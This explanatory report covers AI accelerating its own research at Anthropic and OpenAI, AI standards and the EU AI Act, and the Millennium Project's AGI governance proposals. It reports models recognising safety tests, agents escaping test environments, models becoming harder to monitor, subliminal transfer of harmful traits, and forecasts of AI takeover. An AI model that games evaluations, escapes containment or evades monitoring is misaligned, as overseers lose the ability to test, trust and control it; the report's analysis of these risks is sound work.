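Even if LeCun is right, language models could help researchers find a better approach. Genewein and colleagues note that AI that falls short of AGI may still speed up the search for a new paradigm. The passage to superintelligence would then start later but would not necessarily be slower, because the chips companies had bought for language models might also run whatever replaced them.

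## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is already speeding up its own development. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, mostly because Claude helped with the research. The estimate covers only one company and mainly tasks with clear answers. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising, so a doubling alone does not amount to one.

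### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work from start to finish while people supervise. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports that this share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August (26 percent, according to Anthropic).

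One reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Another is that the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up a project. If Claude finished its quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take three quarters of the time, making it a third faster. The real effect could be larger, because people also use Claude for the work it doesn't lead.

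Anthropic tracks speed separately because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and requires the automation of research to be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

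Anthropic invited METR, a testing organisation, to check this. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its early November filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic still said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that the company said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold.

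### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's main study is the most detailed outside look at the question so far. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

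METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than about 2 times. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that these factors can't explain why it has lasted.

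Most of the help comes from people using Claude as an assistant. One researcher told METR that promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.

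Outsiders could hardly have seen the acceleration, because the evidence for it comes partly from three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone show one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged trend.

### How solid is the doubling?

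Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that the rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was only catching up, its acceleration is much weaker evidence about AI as a whole.

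The philosopher Toby Ord also estimates that the trend is only 1.4 times as steep, but for a different reason. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and his estimate excludes that gain. If AI caused 80 percent of an acceleration that size, it would add about a third to Anthropic's old speed.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were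 commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. One partial check comes from the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who tried to cast doubt on the result with public data and says he came away convinced.

The staff surveys sound more dramatic than the test scores, but they were informal polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

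All the test scores come from tasks that are easy to mark, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. But the tests can also miss progress. METR found little acceleration in mathematics scores during a period when AI began to solve famous open problems.

The safest reading of the public evidence seems to be that AI development has sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2. AI's contribution to that speedup is less certain, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure.

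### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time.

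The figure counts hours of running time, and an agent can run for hours without finding anything. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI expects research to speed up less than such numbers suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's time.

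OpenAI also used an automated classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. They were better at fixing faulty research software, and one team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues after attendance declined.

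A small experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026 found a similar limit. Agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers can't establish a general rule, though this finding agrees with OpenAI's data in suggesting that agents can build and run an experiment before they can reliably judge its value.

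The futurist Ramez Naam thinks data from real workplaces contradicts forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looks at the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent success inside OpenAI. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests predicted. Real tasks have vague goals and messy surroundings, while test designers tend to choose tasks that a computer can grade. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail, so his evidence doesn't directly refute METR's. AI could also double the pace of research by doing many short tasks very quickly, even if it couldn't finish long ones alone.

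### Time horizons and Epoch's index

The tests Naam mentions measure a model's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model. At 80 percent success, its horizon was only 27 minutes. The shorter figure is a better guide to what people can safely leave to a model.

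The measure no longer works for the strongest models. METR needs enough long tasks to find the length at which a model fails half the time, but it has few that take people more than a day or two. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A better model would get the same score, so these tests can't show whether progress sped up during 2026.

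Epoch AI's index has no such ceiling, because it combines many tests of different difficulty. According to Epoch AI, the best public score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by a roughly steady 14 or 15 points a year. The acceleration came before coding agents did much of the laboratories' work, and there is no second one in the public data.

Epoch AI's trend line is the best evidence against a general acceleration, but it covers only released models, and Anthropic's acceleration is clearest in models the public can't use. If those models are as good as METR's data suggest, and Anthropic releases them, the line should become steeper too.

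### From twice as fast to self-sustaining

Even a true doubling could be a one-off, after which Anthropic's models would keep improving at a faster but constant rate.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in three steps that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
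2. Finding better algorithms takes chips for experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a factor of two to three in algorithms needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

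A tenfold gain is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the surveys are weak and each step in the calculation includes a guess. But if Cotra is right, her result supports both sides of the debate, because AI has made researchers far more productive but has only doubled the pace of progress. Experiments and harder problems would have absorbed most of the gain.

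Cotra thinks a reasonable default is that researchers will speed up more and more as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would be enough for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. METR's finding doesn't show such an acceleration, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing, even if that growth didn't change the pace. Cunningham and colleagues also warn against treating full automation of research as proof of a self-sustaining acceleration, which also depends on r, the returns to research.

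Their figures are a productivity gain of 9 percent per index point and the 15 percent needed for the loop to sustain itself. In Anthropic's newer surveys, productivity doubled between two models. As a rough comparison, doubling takes eight points at 9 percent per point and five at 15 percent. If Anthropic's models now gain about 28 points a year, twice Epoch AI's recent rate, they gain eight points in three to four months, which is about the time between the two surveys. So even if the newer answers are accurate, they fit the old 9 percent and give no sign that the loop has become self-sustaining.

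In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply that it needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger, in which case a modest improvement in how much AI helps could be enough. Naam wrote before METR published its findings, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

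### What the forecasters expect

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is the best-known forecast of an abrupt escalation. In its darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and people have lost control of their future. How accurate the scenario has been so far depends on the measure. 80,000 Hours notes that the doubling METR found does not happen in the scenario until early 2027, which puts Anthropic a few months ahead of it. But in Naam's workplace data, AI is well behind the scenario in the length of task it can complete.

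Other short forecasts extend recent trends. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He had only a few months of data, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. In 80,000 Hours' illustration of how it could compound, each round brings two years of progress, and the rounds take twelve months, then six, then three, then six weeks, though nobody has yet observed even the second round. If the halving never stopped, all the later rounds together would take no longer than the first.

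METR's report changed the minds of some people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

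In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a much slower transition. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among a group of forecasters with strong track records. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Based on recent test results, the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

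In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others published a joint paper with a forecast between these extremes. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The group includes both prominent critics of the race to build AI and people who help run it.

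Paul Christiano's latest forecast is perhaps the most surprising, because for years he was the main defender of a continuous takeoff. In three public lectures in November 2026, he said that AI will probably start to improve much faster within a year or two, as it automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. He sees a high risk that AI takes control from people within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about one half. He stresses that such numbers are subjective, because they can't be derived from a model or from past cases. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

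He may still hold his old view, since progress can be continuous and still very fast. But his new dates fit badly with his economic test from 2018. If AI became able to overpower governments in 2027, the four-year doubling of world output that he once expected to come first would not have happened.

### Evidence that would favour one side

The most useful number to watch over the next year is the ratio of Anthropic's pace of progress to its pace before October 2025, which is now about two. If the ratio rises to three or four while computing power grows no faster than before, abrupt escalation becomes considerably more likely. If it stays near two, AI has sped up progress without starting an intelligence explosion. If it falls back once the gain from Mythos has passed, Ord's explanation was probably right.

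The same change at other companies would be stronger evidence than another good year at Anthropic, because it would rule out catching up as the explanation. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published a curve showing its models' perplexity falling. Similar curves from its rivals would make it easier to compare the companies.

The work people still have to do is also evidence of whether the transition will be gradual. If agents finish week-long projects without intervention and the original authors accept the results, the strongest current evidence for a gradual transition will no longer hold. But if people stay just as busy choosing questions and correcting mistakes while agents write more and more code, the limits in OpenAI's data will probably last.

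The most direct test would be to hold a laboratory's computing power and staff constant and see whether its research kept accelerating for several months. If it did, the loop would be sustaining itself in the sense that Cunningham and colleagues define. No laboratory has published such a result. The evidence may arrive late, since Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025 and METR could not publish its assessment until November 2026.

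## Which standards exist for AI, and why do they fit narrow systems better than general ones?

Dozens of AI standards exist, on topics such as vocabulary, risk management, company procedures and record-keeping. Most work best when someone can state in advance what a system is for and where people will use it, and when the system stays the same after testing. A program that finds tumours in scans meets these conditions, but an agent that writes software, browses the web and messages strangers does not. The European Union regulates the models behind such agents separately, through legal duties and a code of practice.

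### From draft to legal force

Most international AI standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and governments to a joint committee on AI. The committee writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

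The published standard is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract, or an auditor can certify that a company follows it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to comment early on planned American standards for AI agents, before those standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors.

A law can also refer to a standard. In the EU, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write standards to support particular laws. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether a standard reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can still comply in another way, but it has to show that its method is good enough.

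CEN and CENELEC normally collect comments on a draft in a public enquiry and then hold a formal vote. For AI standards, they may skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they do, they can't address comments from the enquiry until the next version.

### The international and American standards

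ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), gives contracts and other standards a shared set of terms. It defines narrow AI as a system focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem. General AI handles a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance", though a note adds that people often use the term for systems that can do everything a human can. By the main definition, today's chatbots probably count as general AI.

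The standard also defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", and an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside oversight. Many products that companies call autonomous are only "automated" under the standard. A superintelligence that develops its own goals, as the Millennium Project describes it, would be autonomous, but it is unclear whether it would still count as an AI system, because its objectives would no longer come from people.

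ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies ISO's general risk management method to AI. A company lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful each failure is, decides what to do about it, and repeats the process as circumstances change. The document is guidance, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements against which an auditor can certify a company. The company must adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess the effects of its systems on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. A hospital and a chatbot company can both follow the standard because it concerns how an organisation works, whatever its product. For the same reason, a certificate is weak evidence of how dangerous a particular model is. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. In 2026 it still reported incidents similar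 to OpenAI's Hugging Face attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is also voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. To "map" a system, a company describes its purpose, its setting and the people it affects. The company then measures the risks it has found and decides how to deal with them. In 2024 NIST added a supplement for generative AI that lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons.

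### The European standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for these duties. The first, EN 18286, covers quality management, which is a company's procedures for controlling, documenting and maintaining its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a way to comply with Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, records that the standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026.

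The other main standards for the Act are still drafts. The table gives the dates from the CEN-CENELEC catalogue entries *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
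| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, the automatic recording of what a system does | Draft, publication planned for May 2027 |

According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the European AI committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. One published standard sets out the skills that a professional AI ethicist needs.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI, partly so that the standards can be ready first. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

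### A known purpose

The high-risk rules depend most clearly on a known purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider must state what a system is for before selling it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that if this purpose doesn't match one of the listed uses, the system can't count as high-risk under the list. The guidelines treat several agents working together as one system only where their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts.

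The rules for products depend less on what the maker says. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is high-risk even if the maker describes it as an energy saver, because a failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. Regulators can recognize this risk because they know where the software will run and what it controls.

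Standards writers know that products change, so the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 includes stages for continuous validation and for re-evaluation after release. Re-evaluation works well when the maker knows what has changed and which test to repeat.

### Certifying a tumour detector and an agent

Suppose a company wants a tumour detector certified. It states that the program marks possible tumours in chest scans of adults, for a radiologist to review. The assessor then knows to test it on scans of adults, from the machines hospitals use, with confirmed diagnoses. If the program finds 940 of 1,000 known tumours, its true detection rate for similar patients is probably between 92.5 and 95.5 percent. The assessor can compare that with radiologists' results and certify one fixed version. The US Food and Drug Administration also approves some changes in advance, if the maker has described them and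 how it will test them.

Suppose the same assessor receives an agent that can write and run software, browse the web and write persuasive messages. Its maker states that it helps with office work. Nobody can write a complete list of its uses, because an agent that can find a fault in a customer's software can also find one in a bank's. If the agent has 20 tools and a task takes five steps, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of tools, without counting the different inputs the agent could give each one.

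The assessor could test a sample of tasks instead. If the agent does nothing dangerous in 3,000 tests, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it would act dangerously in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar tasks. If customers give the agent ten million tasks a day, a rate just under this limit would still mean almost 10,000 dangerous actions daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for tasks like the ones in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones.

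Some abilities also become apparent only after release. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for a version of GPT-3. Its score on one set of problems rose from 18 to 79 percent, although the model had not changed. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a newer example. A certificate based on the lower score would have underestimated what customers could do with the model.

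The agent might also behave differently when it recognises a test. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Engineers wrote that deception, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse otherwise. A tumour detector doesn't have this problem as long as the test scans look like ordinary ones.

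Updates are also harder to assess in general systems. The maker of a tumour detector can run the old test on a new version, because the task is still to find tumours. A new version of a general agent may be able to do things that the old test never measured, so the assessor needs a new test as well as a new result. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If a system improved itself, its test and result could go out of date every few days.

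An assessor could still certify parts of the agent's set-up, such as outside software that logs every action or blocks payments that no person has approved. These checks are worth having and don't require a complete list of uses, but they don't show that the agent is safe overall.

### Standards work on agents in 2026

Standards bodies have started to work on general systems but have produced little so far. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols for connecting agents to other software, and research on agents' security and identity. The work on identity could help websites establish whose agent is visiting and what it may do. An agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to identify itself, but websites could refuse agents without proof of identity.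 The initiative's main aim is to get people to adopt agents with confidence, and the announcement doesn't mention self-improvement.

In April 2026, Singapore proposed a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to Indiplomacy (2026), it covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The standard would make test results easier to compare, but it can't supply the missing list of uses. ISO and IEC are also preparing a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, ISO/IEC 42102, which ISO/IEC (2024) proposed publishing in April 2027. The taxonomy might one day classify AI abilities the way the driving-automation levels classify cars.

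The best-known AI standards from IEEE, the engineers' association, are its 7000 series, which covers ethical design, transparency and other topics. No published ISO, IEEE or NIST standard seems to set requirements for a system that improves itself, though committees have many drafts in progress and some may be relevant.

### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act partly avoids the problem of the unknown purpose. According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

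Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives five examples: incidents with chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, and damage to fundamental rights. A provider has to consider these whatever it says the model is for. So these rules would cover the agent that only "helps with office work" if the model behind it were capable enough.

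The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is easy to check but measures ability only roughly. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, in three years developers could need only about 4% as many calculations to match a model trained at the threshold today. The Commission can designate models below the threshold individually, but it first has to learn what they can do.

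The Act does not specify how a company should assess and reduce these risks, and no European standard for general-purpose models exists yet. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 serves in place of one. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

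Under that chapter, the makers of the most advanced models write a Safety and Security Framework. It sets out how they will assess each systemic risk, what level of risk they accept and which safeguards they will add as models become more capable. They must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. This requirement comes closer to planning for a transition than anything in the ISO standards.

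The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses another part of the chapter, Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who oversees the risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. These people need enough money, staff, information and computing power. The requirements resemble those in ISO/IEC 42001, but the Code ties the procedures to particular models and to the risks named in the law. The Code largely leaves the exact limits to companies' own frameworks, so two companies could both comply while accepting different levels of danger.

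### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

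The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

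In early November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. Companies must report serious incidents, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that both had done so. But she told ECO and other reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

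Whether the Act covers these incidents at all is also disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

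If the Commission's reading is right, the Act covers a model that escapes but not the testing that preceded the escape. That is a serious gap for the transition to superintelligence, because a company could spend months using an unreleased model to build the next one without selling either. The Commission may still learn that such a model exists before its release, because it notes in guidance on the new powers that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. However, a notification would tell it much less than an inspection.

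Checking what companies report takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In a letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups warn EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify for itself how much computing power a company has used and whether its test results are correct.

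## What rules did the Millennium Project and the UN expert panel propose for the transition?

The Millennium Project, a futures organisation, has drawn up about 40 possible rules for AGI. The one people rated highest was that an AGI must not be able to disable its off-switch. In 2025 a panel led by the organisation's head, Jerome Glenn, recommended that the UN create an observatory for AGI and a certification system, agree on a convention, and study whether to set up an agency. The UN has instead created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in general.

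### Glenn's claim about initial conditions

Glenn, a voting member of an IEEE working group on AI governance, objected that the existing standards covered only narrow AI. Glenn (2023) claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper for the European Commission, that the initial conditions for AGI will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity.

Glenn's reasoning is roughly that superintelligence will probably grow out of AGI. By the Millennium Project's definition, people can't control superintelligence once it exists, so they can influence it only beforehand, through the values, limits and controls they give to AGI. A treaty might take ten or twenty years or more, and AGI might arrive just as soon, so Glenn wanted the work to start at once.

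Later in the paper, Glenn writes that the initial conditions "will determine or at least influence" how beneficial superintelligence is. The weaker claim, that they influence it, is almost certainly true, but a government can't judge from it how much effort the conditions deserve.

His examples of good conditions include continuous audits, an off-switch that activates automatically when an audit fails, human supervision whenever the system copies itself, and a log of changes to its neural network, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The list also includes the question of how an AGI could be more intelligent than people without having more power than they do.

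### What would have to carry over

Suppose a company builds an AGI that cares about people, accepts being switched off and undergoes constant audits. The AGI designs a better system, which designs a still better one, and so on until one is superintelligent. Glenn's strong claim holds only if the first system's good qualities survive every step.

Values are probably the hardest part. The first system must really have them, rather than just behave well during tests. It must then pass them on, and it could fail even if it tries, because, like its makers, it has to give values to something more capable than itself. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing the values on intact, they would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving 10 generations and a 60 percent chance of surviving 50, assuming nobody checks and repairs the generations in between. Good checks would improve the odds,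 but the outcome would then depend on the checks as well as on the initial conditions.

Some evidence suggests that traits can pass from one model to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists contained no reference to owls. The effect disappeared when the two models started from different base models, so it is weak evidence about a successor with a new design. Harmful traits also passed on this way, which suggests that bad initial conditions could carry over as easily as good ones.

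Someone has to fit off-switches, audits and logs to every new system, and each time they have to work on a more capable one. Even if nine companies accept the conditions, superintelligence may develop from the AGI of a tenth that doesn't. Glenn also recognized this problem. In the darkest scenario in his paper, AGIs from different countries, companies and criminal groups interact online, and superintelligence emerges from their interactions without anyone noticing.

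The Millennium Project asked experts about initial conditions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted proof that every required safety property stays in place as a system evolves. If this is too difficult, he would restrict developers to kinds of AI that allow such proofs, such as systems that only answer yes or no by sound logical or probabilistic steps. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, thought that rules or guard rails might be clearer than initial conditions. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubted that initial conditions were enough to predict the outcome with certainty.

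Russell's demand for a proof is the right test for Glenn's strong claim, but nobody can yet provide one for a large language model. The weaker claim doesn't need a proof, but if it is true, people have to get things right at many later points as well as at the start.

It is also unclear what counts as the start. Glenn (2026) distinguishes three stages in his slides, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Early AGI equals or surpasses people in diverse cognitive tasks, and he notes that some say it already exists. Middle AGI rewrites its own code and improves itself, which he thinks could happen in two to five years, and later AGI turns into superintelligence. If early AGI is already here, it arrived without most of his conditions in place. His claim can then hold only if the conditions that matter are those in place when self-improvement begins.

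### Twenty-two questions for 55 experts

Russell, Cerf and Wolfram gave their answers in the first phase of the Millennium Project's study, in 2023. Glenn's team wrote 22 questions, including which enforcement powers a treaty would need and whether AGIs should have rights. It listed 55 experts from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia, who could answer as many questions as they liked.

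The team interviewed some of the experts, received written answers from others, and took the remaining views from public statements. Sam Altman's views came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. ChatGPT, which is not on the list of experts, also answered the question about preventing an AGI arms race.

This makes it impossible to count how many experts favoured a proposal, but the answers show how widely they disagreed. David Kelley of AGI Lab wanted researchers to set their own oversight, without any government mandate. An anonymous expert retired from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, thought that if nobody could guarantee a safe superintelligence, countries might first need a pause of 10 to 20 years and might eventually have to destroy almost all their computers. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, thought that who owned the AGIs and what work they did would matter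 more than any regulation.

### The rules and their scores

For the second phase, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) invited everyone who studied or worked on the subject to rate possible rules. In a real-time Delphi survey, participants can return until the deadline to read one another's comments and change their own answers.

The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) reports 335 participants from 65 countries. The project's original report, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), counts 338 people who signed in, but only 229 of them answered at least one question.

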